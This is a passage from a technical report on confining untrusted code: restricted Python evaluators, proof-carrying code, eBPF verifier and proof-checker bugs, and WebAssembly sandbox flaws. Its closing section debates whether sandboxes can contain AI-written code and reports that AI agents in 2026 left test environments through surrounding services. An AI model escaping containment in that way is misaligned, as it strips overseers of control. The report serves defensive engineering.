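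An ordinary asteval formula can therefore read any file that the calling program can read, and it may be able to write files too. This is documented behaviour, and an attacker doesn't need a bug to use it. A host that relied on the phrase "mathematical expressions" would be wrong about the first of the three claims, that the program only computes.

Newville has reduced the collection over time. After the IBM audit, he removed the parts of numpy for linear algebra, Fourier transforms and polynomials. All three subjects are pure mathematics, but their modules also exposed objects that an attacker could exploit. In December 2025 he removed a function that treats a file on disk as an array. AutoML-Zero needed no such removals because Real and colleagues gave programs only individual matrix operations, not the library around them. A host can get numpy's speed in the same way, by wrapping each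 operation it needs in a small function that accepts and returns only plain arrays of numbers.

### What it costs never to grant the power

A gap in a list of forbidden features can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, but users notice and complain when an oversight in a closed language shuts out useful programs.

Writing a separate grammar takes a good deal of work and leaves out many features. Newville tried one for asteval at first, and according to asteval's documentation, it worked but was error-prone and difficult to maintain. Switching to Python's own parser removed a whole class of mistakes and made loops, complex numbers and user-defined functions fairly easy to add. Users who knew Python also had little to learn. But each of these conveniences brought in more of the language, which he then had to restrict.

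Changing a library's approach later is also difficult. The current simpleeval includes an optional allowlist of attributes for each basic type, such as numbers and text, and Fairhead plans to make it the default in version 2. Version 1.0 fixed another escape but postponed such improvements because, according to the release notes reproduced by Safety, they would break existing programs.

The tests of STELP suggested that these drawbacks matter less when machines write the programs. A new language for evolved programs has no existing users whose formulas might break. Language models are trained on far more Python than any new language, so a host that uses a new language may still get somewhat worse programs, but it has much less reason than Newville did to start from Python.

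### The maintainers' side

These libraries are open-source projects, and an older copy of asteval's documentation says that volunteers write the library and cannot guarantee its safety against malicious attacks. Fairhead ends his description of simpleeval by warning that many clever people think it impossible to confine code inside standard Python. But a programmer without a restricted evaluator might well use the built-in `eval`, which is often worse. Two well-known mathematical libraries, numexpr and SymPy, pass expressions to `eval`, according to asteval's documentation.

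Many uses also involve no attacker. A physicist who types a formula into a curve-fitting program on her own computer could delete her own files anyway, so asteval mainly protects her from accidents. This defence works less well for expr-eval and simpleeval, whose stated uses include formulas from other people. Fairhead mentions web applications, and his description of simpleeval says near the top that it "should be completely safe" in the operations it allows. The warning comes at the end, where a programmer in a hurry may not see it.

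The maintainers of the Python libraries responded quickly. Newville released the January 2025 repairs four days before the first advisory appeared, and the repair for the September 2026 flaw was available more than three weeks before its CVE record. A fixed version of simpleeval was available when its advisory came out. The original expr-eval, by contrast, has had no release since September 2019. CERT Coordination Center contacted its maintainer on 11 September 2025 and received no statement. TechRadar reported a repaired version 2.0.3, but OSV still listed no fixed release of the original in September 2026. According to Yarn's *expr-eval-fork*, the fork exists because the original project had earlier accepted a security repair but never released it.

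Even a quick repair takes time to reach the programs that contain the library. Chainguard's *CGA-24f7-7gpv-jvvh* (2026) shows that the company's packaged copy of checkov, a tool that scans configuration files for security mistakes, still contained asteval 1.0.6 in August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-32640*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Red Hat software affected by the simpleeval flaw, including a server that filters the input and output of language models. Red Hat repaired that server in July, nearly four months after the repair to simpleeval itself. Whether an attacker could have used the flaw there depends on what the server passed to the library.

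### A test for any "safe evaluator"

Four questions help to judge a library of this kind, and its documentation usually answers them.

1. **What can a value be?** Plain numbers lead nowhere. Functions, modules and other objects from the host's language may lead to the rest of that language.
2. **Can a formula look inside a value?** If it can ask for attributes or call methods, the host has to know what every one of them does.
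3. **What happens to a feature nobody considered?** The evaluator should refuse it. A list of forbidden names lets it through.
4. **Does every permitted function only calculate, whatever its arguments?** This includes functions that came with a numerical library and those the host added itself.

The seven-operation language passes all four parts of the test. With its default settings, asteval fails all four because its values are Python objects, most of their public attributes are available, it relies partly on lists of forbidden features, and it can open files. For simpleeval, the result depends largely on the host, because a formula that receives only numbers can reach far less than one that receives a module. A library that fails the test may still suit formulas that its own users write. A host that runs strangers' programs should choose another library, or at least run the evaluator in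 a separate process with almost no authority.

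## What does a proof attached to the code add, and who checks the checker?

The verifier for the seven-operation language can check addresses by reading them, because every instruction spells out its cell number. Fast code rarely spells out every address. A program that adds up an array, for example, calculates each number's address as it runs, and checking that it uses only permitted operations can't establish that all those addresses lie inside the array. WebAssembly runtimes enforce the bounds during execution. With *proof-carrying code*, the method behind Chlipala's proposed market, the producer supplies a proof that the addresses stay in bounds, and the host checks it before running the code.

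### From policy to proof

In the version that Necula set out in 1997, the process has four steps.

1. The host publishes its safety policy. The policy lists the operations that could do harm, such as reading memory, and gives the condition under which each is safe. It also states what a program may assume when it starts and what must be true when it finishes.
2. A *condition generator* reads the program and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
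3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
4. The host runs the condition generator itself on the code it received, and a small *proof checker* tests whether the attached proof really proves the resulting formula.

The host works out the formula for itself, so it rejects a valid proof of something else. If an attacker alters the code in transit, the formula usually changes and the original proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered program also obeys the policy.

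### One condition worked by hand

Suppose the host gives a program an array of `n` numbers, each eight bytes long, starting at address `a`. The policy allows the program to read eight bytes only if all of them lie inside the array. The program is meant to read entry `i`, where `i` comes from outside the program and could have any value.

```
1  if i < 0, go to line 4
2  if i >= n, go to line 4
3  x = the eight bytes at address a + 8*i
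4  return
```

The condition generator works backwards from the last line.

| Line | What must be true just before it runs |
|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing, because this policy makes no demands on the result |
| 3 | `a ≤ a + 8i` and `a + 8i + 8 ≤ a + 8n` |
| 2 | If `i < n`, the condition for line 3 |
| 1 | If `i ≥ 0`, the condition for line 2 |

The producer has to prove the condition for line 1 for every possible `i`. In other words, whenever `i` is at least 0 and less than `n`, the eight bytes must start no earlier than the array and end no later. Seven steps are enough:

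1. `0 ≤ i`, from the test in line 1.
2. `0 ≤ 8i`, multiplying step 1 by 8.
3. `a ≤ a + 8i`, adding `a` to both sides. This is the first half of the condition.
4. `i < n`, from the test in line 2.
5. `i + 1 ≤ n`, from step 4, because `i` and `n` are whole numbers.
6. `8i + 8 ≤ 8n`, multiplying step 5 by 8.
7. `a + 8i + 8 ≤ a + 8n`, adding `a` to both sides. This is the second half.

If the programmer had mistakenly written `i > n` in line 2, the program could read one entry past the end. The formula would then be false for `i = n`, so no proof of it would exist.

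Steps 2 and 6 also depend on the policy guaranteeing that the whole array fits in the host's memory, so that `a + 8n` is still a valid 64-bit number. Processors store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around to a small or negative one. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by 8 is valid only if neither side wraps, which the guarantee ensures here. A checker that allowed these steps without it would accept proofs of false statements.

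The generator cannot go round a loop forever, so the producer must also supply an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that is true at the start of every pass, such as "`i` is between 0 and `n`". The generator then lists what must be proved: that the invariant holds on the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it makes every memory access in the loop safe. Necula's generator requires an invariant wherever the program jumps backwards, so it needs to go through the code only once.

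### Why finding a proof costs more than checking one

Finding a proof requires working out which facts matter and in what order to combine them. This is easy in the bounds example, but a longer program may need an invariant that relates several variables. Rice's theorem implies that no automatic method can find a proof for every safe program.

Each step in the proof names a rule and the earlier steps it uses, so the checker only has to confirm that the rule permits the conclusion, without searching for a proof itself. For step 7, it looks only at step 6, the rule for adding a number to both sides, and the promise about the size of memory. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects the whole proof without trying to repair it. The checker's work grows with the length of the proof, regardless of how long the producer took to find it.

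### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tried this in 1996 on packet filters. These are small routines that the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, runs on each incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. A faulty filter can crash the whole machine because it runs inside the kernel and is not isolated from the rest of it.

The policy for packet filters in Necula and Lee's paper has four rules. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forwards, and must leave certain processor registers unchanged. Because filters can only jump forwards, no instruction can run twice, so every filter finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The simplest compares a single 16-bit value and accepts all packets that use the internet protocol. Another looks for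 packets addressed to a particular port, and uses a byte in the packet's header to calculate where the port number is. Its proof must cover every value that a sender could put in that byte.

Their theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. The filters were faster than interpreted filters, filters protected by software fault isolation (which adds protective instructions to the code), and filters written in the safe language Modula-3. Part of that advantage probably comes from hand-tuned assembly language. But a kernel could not have accepted hand-tuned assembly from a stranger without a proof, so the extra speed still counts in favour of proofs.

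The experiment was small, and Necula and Lee called their prover a toy. When it could not complete a proof, a programmer had to add new facts about arithmetic, which it then used as axioms. If a host accepted a false axiom, a producer could use it to prove that dangerous code was safe. The policy also set no requirements for the filters' answers, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed.

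### Compilers that supply the proof

Few producers would write such proofs by hand. A *certifying compiler* produces a proof for each program it compiles. This is easier than proving arbitrary machine code safe, because the compiler starts from a language whose types already rule out many bad memory accesses, and it inserts many of the bounds tests itself. Necula's later textbook chapter describes an architecture called Touchstone that scaled to very large programs. Its policy for Java's type system has about 150 proof rules, and the host has to trust all of them, as well as the condition generator and the checker.

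An alternative called foundational proof-carrying code reduces this trusted base. Its proofs start from the basic rules of logic and a description of what the processor's instructions do, so the producer has to prove the typing rules instead of assuming them. This makes the proofs longer and gives the producer more work.

A *certified compiler* has been proved, once for all programs, to produce code that behaves as the source code specifies. CompCert, a compiler for C, is the best-known example. The guarantee is useful mainly to a host that compiles source code itself, because a host that receives machine code from a stranger can't tell which compiler produced it. A certified compiler will also preserve any unsafe behavior in the source program.

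The host doesn't have to trust a certifying compiler, because the host checks the machine code the compiler produces. Ken Thompson's altered compiler could not have inserted code that broke the safety policy, because no valid proof would exist for that code. It could still have inserted a backdoor that obeyed the policy and gave wrong answers.

### Linux checks without a proof

The interpreted filters in Necula and Lee's comparison were Berkeley Packet Filters (BPF). Their descendant, extended BPF or *eBPF*, now runs inside the Linux kernel in large data centres, where it directs network traffic, monitors performance and enforces security rules. An eBPF program can call a set of kernel functions known as *helpers*, store data in tables that other programs read, and send out records of events, so it is usually not a pure function.

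The kernel uses its own verifier instead of requiring a proof. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tries to establish that every memory access is valid, that the program finishes and that it uses the helpers correctly. Along each path, it records the range of values each register could hold and which of the register's bits are known. Because no proof comes with the program, the verifier has to find the argument for safety as well as check it, and it has to do both quickly because somebody is waiting for the program to load.

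*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two pieces of data one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up `u` bytes, where `u` is between 0 and 800, and the second takes up at most the remaining `800 - u`. The second piece can therefore never end later than byte `u + (800 - u)`, which is 800. But the verifier records only that the second piece's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800, not that the maximum length depends on the starting position. It therefore cannot rule out that the data ends at byte 1,600.

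### Safe programs that Linux turned away

Such rejections cause developers a lot of work. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to three popular eBPF projects because the verifier had rejected a safe program. Most often, in 27 cases, developers split up or simplified the program to fit within the verifier's limits. In another 22, they rewrote source code so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier could analyse. Others worked around known bugs in the verifier. The developers of BMC, a cache for web data, had to split what should have been two programs into seven.

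Jia and colleagues searched for such changes, so the figure shows what kinds of trouble occur but not how often. Their solution, Rex, drops the verifier and requires programs to be written in a safe subset of Rust, with extra checks at run time. The host has to trust the Rust compiler instead of the verifier.

Wrongly rejecting a program can also cause an outage. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) cites an incident in which the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections. The cause was a type of fault that had been in Linux for years. Suppose a register must hold 15 and the program tests whether it is at most 10. The "yes" branch can never run, but an older version of the verifier followed it anyway and computed a range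 with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. It then discarded everything it had established about the register's bounds, and could then reject the program because of code that would never run.

### Faulty programs that Linux let in

In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) found nine bugs in 115 real eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted. They used a language model to translate each program from C into Rust, then used symbolic execution to check whether the two versions behaved identically. A difference meant that either the translation was wrong or the Rust version had fixed a bug in the original. They fully proved equivalence for 109 of the programs.

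Two of the bugs leaked addresses from inside the kernel. Linux places its kernel at a random position in memory so that attackers can't predict where its code is, and a leaked address reveals that position. One program, `bashreadline`, reports the commands that people type. It sent an 84-byte record each time without clearing it first, so after a short command the rest of the record contained leftover kernel data. The other, `filetop`, copied 4,096 bytes starting at each file name, although most names are far shorter.

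The remaining bugs gave wrong results without leaking kernel addresses. Two programs cut off command names after 8 of 16 bytes. Katran, Meta's load balancer, contained an assignment where its author meant a comparison. BMC returned the number 2 to mean "let this packet through", but 2 means "discard it" at that point in the network code.

In all nine cases the verifier did what its designers intended. They chose to let programs with sufficient privileges use memory without clearing it first, and the verifier has no rule about where a file name ends or what the number 2 should mean. If the producers had attached proofs for the same policy, the proofs would have been valid and the bugs would still be there. Eight of the nine now have fixes.

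The verifier has also been unsound at times, meaning that it could accept unsafe programs. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports on Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's code into logic and looks for mistakes. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 versions of Linux. New bugs continue to appear. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026), a digest of kernel changes, describes a group of repairs in September 2026 for flaws that had allowed unsafe programs through. In one of them, comparing two pointers could make the verifier stop treating a pointer as possibly empty. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025), point out that ordinary testing tends to miss such flaws because nothing visible happens when a verifier accepts a program it should have rejected.

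This record is discouraging for a host that expects hostile producers. According to Jia and colleagues, eBPF in practice no longer aims to protect the kernel from attackers who load their own programs. Administrators load the programs, and the verifier is meant to catch their mistakes.

### Attached proofs return to the kernel

At the 2021 Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, researchers proposed going back to attached proofs. Programs outside the kernel would find the proofs, and the kernel would keep only a checker. Cai and colleagues report that the resulting project, ExoBPF, ended because the proofs were very large.

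The eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, asks for much less. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, describes a system that keeps the existing verifier and requests a proof only when it gets stuck. For the 800-byte buffer, it works like this:

1. The verifier reaches the second write and cannot establish that it stays inside the buffer.
2. It goes back over the path and collects exact expressions for the position and the length, in place of ranges.
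3. It builds a formula which is true only if the program can take this path and write past the end.
4. The kernel sends the formula to an ordinary program, which uses an automatic solver called cvc5 to prove that the formula can never be true.
5. The kernel checks the proof, and the verifier carries on with the more precise information.

The proof for this example has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. It centres on the equation `u + (800 - u) = 800`, and most of the other steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. In a related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler finds the proofs in advance and delivers them with the program, which is closer to Necula and Lee's original arrangement.

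The solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code and the checker has about 5,000, so the host can use a very complicated program while trusting a much smaller one. In Sun's tests, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, and checking the largest proofs, of up to 8.4 megabytes, took about three seconds. The success rate depends heavily on the choice of programs. Starovoitov (2025), a kernel maintainer, replied that many of the failures he had looked at were alike, and asked what gaps in the verifier the work addressed beyond the three examples in Sun's paper. Sun answered that he had started with 1,588 files and removed duplicates that led the verifier through the same analysis, which left the 512.

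### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

Cai and colleagues then set out to build Keel, a verified replacement for BCF's checker. To prove a checker correct, they first had to write down exactly what each of its 50 proof rules permits. In doing so, they found 13 previously unknown bugs in BCF's code.

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked proof steps | 1 | Two rules accept any equation that the producer supplies |
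| Rules that are mathematically wrong | 6 | A rule about products ignores wraparound |
| Missing checks | 4 | Rules meant for true-or-false statements also accept numbers |
| Memory errors in the checker itself | 2 | The checker writes past the end of an array |

The unchecked steps are the most surprising because genuine proofs routinely use them. They made up 7.2% of the steps in the proofs for BCF's own test programs, and one of the 33 steps for the 800-byte buffer is unchecked. The solver had always supplied true equations for them, so the missing check made no difference. Sun's tests had also found no memory errors, but tests with genuine proofs reveal little about how a checker handles a forged one.

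One of the faulty rules concerns the comparison `y × a < x × a`. For ordinary whole numbers, the rule correctly replaces it with a comparison of `y` and `x`, reversing the order if `a` is negative. The rule can fail for 8-bit numbers, which run from -128 to 127. If `y` is 64, `x` is 0 and `a` is 2, the product 64 × 2 is 128, which doesn't fit and wraps around to -128. Since -128 is less than 0, the original comparison is true, but the replacement is false because 64 is not less than 0. A checker would make the same mistake if it allowed step 6 of the bounds proof without confirming that the numbers fit.

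A single false equation is enough to prove anything. Cai and colleagues used this one to build a 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepts as a refutation of any formula, even obviously true ones. An attacker could attach such a proof to a program that writes outside its buffer, and the verifier would treat the write as safe. When they tried forged proofs on a running kernel with BCF's checker, the kernel accepted them, but a kernel with Keel rejected them.

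These bugs did not put ordinary Linux users at risk, because BCF is research code. Sun posted it as a request for comments, for privileged users only, and Starovoitov began his reply, "This is not a review yet." Daniel Borkmann listed no proof checker in his August 2026 summary of the BPF changes for Linux 7.3, reproduced in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*. Cai and colleagues added BCF's patches to a test version of Linux 6.19 for their experiments. Another group, at the Technical University of Munich, also has only a preliminary prototype, which Fink (2026) offered to kernel developers for comment in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*. Standard Linux kernels use the ordinary eBPF verifier, which has its own history of unsoundness.

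### What a proof about the checker settles

Cai and colleagues proved that Keel accepts a proof only if the formula can never be true, and that it makes no memory errors and releases all the memory it uses. They also proved that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input, so an attacker can't halt the kernel with a small, specially constructed proof. These guarantees cover every possible input and apply to the C program as well as to its mathematical design. Keel was also 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker inside the kernel.

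This rules out forged proofs as far as mathematics can, but the trusted base is still large. It includes the program that turns Keel's verified form into C text, the C compiler, the descriptions of how C and the kernel's functions behave, and the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula to be proved. If a bug makes the verifier write the wrong formula, Keel will correctly check a proof of that wrong formula. And since Keel enforces the same policy as before, a Linux kernel with Keel would still accept `bashreadline` and `filetop`.

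Writing the policy is itself hard. Fink calls it a central problem for attached proofs in eBPF, because the policy has to cover every instruction, helper and resource that the kernel manages, and has to keep up as they change. The policy is much easier to write for a host that runs only mathematics, because there are no helpers to describe. It could be nearly as short as the one for the four packet filters.

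Lean, a general-purpose system for machine-checked mathematics, checks the proofs about Keel. Some checker has to be trusted without a further one to check it, and Lean is a reasonable choice because many people use it for unrelated work and a small core does the checking. Cai and colleagues relied on it heavily. Two AI systems, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, helped to write the Keel checker and its proofs, and the two largest proofs together run to more than 65,000 lines. Nobody has to read those lines to trust them, just as the host in proof-carrying code does not have to follow the producer's reasoning. People do have to read the theorems and definitions, because Lean cannot check whether these express what was intended.

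The fault behind the cluster outage arose in cases that the proofs about the verifier didn't cover. Agni had proved the verifier's operations sound, and Vishwanathan and colleagues don't dispute those proofs. But the proofs relied on an unstated assumption that every register has at least one possible value, and on a branch that can never run, a register has none. Vishwanathan and colleagues have since designed a test for such branches. Its central operation, which they verified with Lean, is now part of mainline Linux.

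## What does a sandbox guarantee about code nobody has proved safe?

Most programs come without a proof of safety. A host can still run one in a *sandbox*, a runtime that confines a program to its own memory and to the services the host grants it. If the program tries to read other people's data, the attempt either fails or reads the program's own memory instead, so the host doesn't have to work out beforehand whether the program will try.

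### Forcing every address into one region

*Software fault isolation* does this for ordinary machine code. The host sets aside one region of memory for a program, and the program must compute every address in a way that cannot point outside it. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a recent system for 64-bit ARM processors, gives each program a 4-gigabyte region that starts at a multiple of 4 gigabytes. The last eight of the starting address's 16 hexadecimal digits are therefore all zero.

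Suppose a region starts at `00000007 00000000`, and the program tries to read an address that belongs to the host.

| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| The program asks for | `00000002 12345678` |
| Keep only the last eight digits | `00000000 12345678` |
| Add the start of the region | `00000007 12345678` |

The read takes place at the last of these addresses, which is inside the region. Eight hexadecimal digits can't exceed `FFFFFFFF`, so the result always lies between `00000007 00000000` and `00000007 FFFFFFFF`. An address already inside the region comes out unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before. If a faulty program produces an address outside the region, it reads the wrong part of its own memory.

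In LFI this takes one extra instruction. Register `x21` holds the start of the region, and `x18` holds the address for the next access:

```
add x18, x21, w5, uxtw
ldr x0, [x18]
```

The first line adds the lower half of register 5 to the start of the region. The second reads memory at the resulting address. The producer's compiler inserts these instructions, but the host doesn't have to trust it, because LFI's verifier checks the finished machine code. The verifier rejects any instruction that writes to `x21`, any that changes `x18` in any other way, and any that accesses memory through a register other than `x18`, with a few exceptions such as the stack pointer. Like the checker for the seven-operation language, it uses an allowlist. It checks each instruction separately and accepts the permitted ones in any order.

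Some accesses could still cross the boundary. For instance, an eight-byte read that starts at the region's last byte would include seven bytes beyond it. In LFI's simpler version, the runtime therefore leaves the 4 gigabytes on either side of the region empty, and the processor stops a program that tries to access them.

### Four billion instructions

The allowlist protects the host only if every instruction on it is harmless. Early versions of LFI allowed instructions that changed registers in ways its designers had overlooked. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, ruled out such oversights by running the verifier on every possible instruction and having an automatic solver examine each one the verifier accepted. Instructions for these processors are 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion possible ones.

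The solver assumed that `x21` held the start of the region, that `x18` and the stack pointer were in or near the region, and that the program was running code inside it. It also assumed that the return-address register could point only into the region or to one of three entry points in the runtime. For each instruction, the solver then had to prove that no read or write outside the region could succeed, and that the instruction either stopped the program or left all these conditions true. A sequence of such instructions of any length is then safe.

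Sotoudeh and Yedidia needed only about 20 lines to state the conditions. Checking took about 20 hours for each of LFI's two versions on a machine with 160 processor cores. The checks exposed gaps in LFI's written specification but no bugs in the verifier.

The proof covers only 64-bit ARM. On x86-64, the usual processor type in PCs and servers, LFI has to permit certain sequences of instructions as units, and there are too many of these sequences to go through one by one. The proof also does not cover race conditions, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. It assumes that ARM's formal description matches the actual chips and that the unverified runtime sets up memory correctly.

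### WebAssembly's private memory

WebAssembly confines programs at a higher level. The validator checks a module's types before it runs, and the import list limits which host functions the module can call. The module's data sits in a *linear memory*, a block of bytes numbered from zero. A pointer in the module is a position in this block, so the module cannot refer to an address elsewhere in the host. The runtime adds the position to the block's real starting address and must ensure that the result stays within the block.

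Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, normally does this without a test before each access. It reserves a stretch of empty addresses after the block, and the processor stops any program that reaches them. Wasmtime adds explicit checks when a host chooses a different memory layout, according to the *Security* page of its documentation.

WebAssembly keeps the call stack separate from the module's data, so the module can't reach the return addresses that the processor jumps to when functions finish. Ordinary programs keep these addresses among their data, where an attacker who can write past the end of an array may be able to replace one and take over the program. A WebAssembly module can also call only whole functions, and when it picks one from a table while running, the runtime checks that the function has the expected type.

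The sandbox gives much less protection within the linear memory. The WebAssembly project's *Security* page notes that writing past the end of one piece of data there can overwrite its neighbour, because the runtime checks only the limits of the whole block. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) found that many classic attacks that no longer work on ordinary programs still work inside WebAssembly ones. An attacker could therefore use an input to make a badly written module return an answer they chose, without escaping the sandbox.

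### What the host still has to trust

| Component | Checked machine code, as in LFI | Compiled WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's compiler | No | No |
| The host's compiler | Not used | Yes |
| The verifier or validator | Yes, though it has a proof on ARM | Yes |
| The runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Functions the host offers | Yes | Yes, unless the import list is empty |
| The operating system and processor | Yes | Yes |

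The biggest difference between LFI and WebAssembly is whether safety depends on the host's compiler. LFI's verifier checks the instructions that will run, whereas WebAssembly's validator checks the module before the host compiles it, so a compiler error can break any guarantee the validator established.

### Two wrong addresses

Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, has made this kind of error. In April 2021, a server program began to crash inside code that Cranelift had compiled from WebAssembly. Fallin (2025), in *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm*, explains how several decisions combined to cause it:

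1. A position in linear memory has 32 bits, but the processor needs a 64-bit number. x86-64 processors clear the upper half of a register whenever they write a 32-bit result to it, so Cranelift left out the instruction that widens the number.
2. When it ran short of registers, Cranelift saved the position to the stack. To save space, it stored only 32 bits.
3. On reloading, it treated those 32 bits as a signed number, which can be negative.

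A bug caused a position in a module's memory to be read as a signed 32-bit number, which turns 3 gigabytes into minus 1 gigabyte. A module that asked for a byte 3 gigabytes into its memory could therefore reach a byte 1 gigabyte before the start. The company Fastly ran such modules on its servers, and Fastly's *Defense in depth* says the exposed area could contain another module's stack and global variables. A separate, harmless bug happened to make an attack harder. Wasmtime now leaves 2 gigabytes empty before each memory by default to catch such errors.

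The 2023 flaw came from doing two operations in the wrong order. Programs often multiply an index by 8 to find an eight-byte number in an array. In WebAssembly, the product must wrap around at 32 bits before the compiler widens it to 64, but Cranelift sometimes widened the index first. For an index of 1,073,741,824, the product should wrap to zero and the module should read from the start of its memory. Instead, it read 8 gigabytes further on. GitLab's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) puts the protected range at up to 6 gigabytes from the start of the memory by default. According to VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024), a module could silently read and write between 6 and 34 gigabytes away.

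Cranelift's developers test it heavily, but Fallin estimates that a flaw this severe still appears about once every two years. *CLIR* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic testing tool that found 24 bugs in Cranelift in 72 hours, 21 of which the developers confirmed. That count probably overstates the risk to a WebAssembly host, because the tool wrote programs directly in Cranelift's internal language, including some that might never result from WebAssembly. In the comparison, two tools that generated WebAssembly found one and three bugs.

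### Verified rules that changed

Cranelift uses a set of rules to turn its internal operations into processor instructions, and one of those rules contained the 2023 flaw. VanHattum and colleagues built a tool that uses a solver to check whether the two sides of a rule give the same result for every possible input. They verified the rules for all of WebAssembly 1.0's integer operations on 64-bit ARM. The tool also detected the 2023 flaw when they ran it on the old x86-64 rule.

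*Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) extended this to nearly all the ARM rules that core WebAssembly can reach, covering 10,807 paths. It took most of its descriptions of the processor from ARM's own specification. The earlier work had wrongly passed a rule for division. Dividing -128 by -1 gives 128, which doesn't fit into a signed 8-bit number, so the program should stop, but Cranelift tested for a 32-bit overflow and missed it. WebAssembly has no 8-bit integers, so this bug did not endanger its users.

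These proofs cover one stage of the compiler. Other stages translate WebAssembly into the internal language, optimise the result and assign registers. The 2021 flaw depended on how the compiler saved and reloaded a register, so verifying the instruction rules alone might well have missed it.

Fallin has tried to check memory accesses in the compiled code instead, so that memory safety would not depend on trusting the compiler. An early prototype increased compile time by 30%. A later one, in which the compiler supplies facts for a checker to confirm, added only 1%. The later prototype worked for memories with a fixed reserved range, but in 2025 Fallin was still looking for a fast method for memories whose limits the program must look up as it runs.

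### The flaws of 2026

In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws at once, three times as many as they announced in all of 2025. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the team found 11 in three weeks with tools based on language models. Two of the flaws could have let a module escape the sandbox.

One of the two escapes was in Cranelift's ARM instruction rules. Researchers had already verified these rules, but version 32 of Wasmtime changed them and nobody updated the formal model to match. Once the team updated the model, the verification tool found the same flaw. The developers now plan to run the verification on every change. The flaw affected only 64-bit WebAssembly memories, and Julia's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory, says the default settings for another protection kept hosts safe. The other escape was in Winch,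 a compiler that hosts have to select. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* says empty regions around the memory did not stop it.

Neither escape affected hosts using Cranelift on x86-64, but a third, less serious flaw did. It involved an instruction that only copies a number into both halves of a vector, so a module containing only mathematics could have triggered it. The flaw could crash the host or cause a read from outside the sandbox, although the program never received the value.

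The imported functions have had flaws too. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates a fault in Wasmtime's file handling 8.8 for severity. The fault affected old release lines that the team had patched in April, so their search, which had concentrated on the compilers and the core of the runtime, had missed it. A host that runs only modules without imports would not have been exposed to this flaw.

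### Can a sandbox hold what an AI writes?

AI researchers and programmers have long disagreed about whether a sandbox could contain code that an AI writes for its own use. Pessimists compare the task to securing web browsers and Java, which have needed constant patches even against purely human attackers. They also argue that checking each piece of code separately is not enough, because an AI's programs will interact. Optimists answer that people have many times built sandboxes that code cannot escape.

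Pessimism about browsers is justified. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) reports that every attack on Chrome that investigators caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages. Bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, accounted for 60% of those attacks. JavaScript engines are hard to secure because they guess the types of a program's values as it runs, generate machine code based on those guesses, and must abandon that code when a guess is wrong.

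The optimists can point to LFI and to earlier systems such as RockSalt and ARMor, whose developers used proof assistants to verify fault-isolation checkers. These checkers do a much simpler job than a browser. A host that needs to run only mathematics can also use a simple design, so the optimists have the better case there, as long as the runtime and hardware are sound.

Ebner's own work weakens the pessimists' case even for complicated engines. SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine that generates machine code while it runs. Ebner proved in Lean that the finished program never crashes, whatever JavaScript it receives. The proof covers the generated code and does not rely on the C compiler. Under his guidance, AI agents wrote about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks. However, ordinary engines support far more of JavaScript, and the theorem does not establish full confinement.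 It guarantees that every request to the operating system is well formed, but the host might not approve of every such request.

If the host grants no authority to any of its sandboxed programs, combining them does not create any. The programs can still pass misleading data to one another or to people. For example, someone might change the host's security settings because of an answer a program returned, and no sandbox prevents that.

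In 2026, AI agents left test environments through the services around them, and AI systems now find software flaws with little effort. Easier searches also help defenders. Wasmtime's team found no new security flaws after its second week of searching, which suggests that a search method can run out of flaws to find in a given piece of code. The files flaw shows that other methods, or searches of other parts of the code, may still find more. A host that is slow to install repairs will be worse off, because attackers can search the same code.

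### Proofs compared with sandboxes

Chlipala lists four advantages of proofs over sandboxes in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. Verified code can run faster because nothing has to monitor it. A proof can establish that a module computes the right function, which no sandbox can do. Sandboxes typically don't stop leaks through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes. And when a sandbox detects misbehaviour, it can often only halt the program, whereas a proof would have revealed the problem before the program ran.

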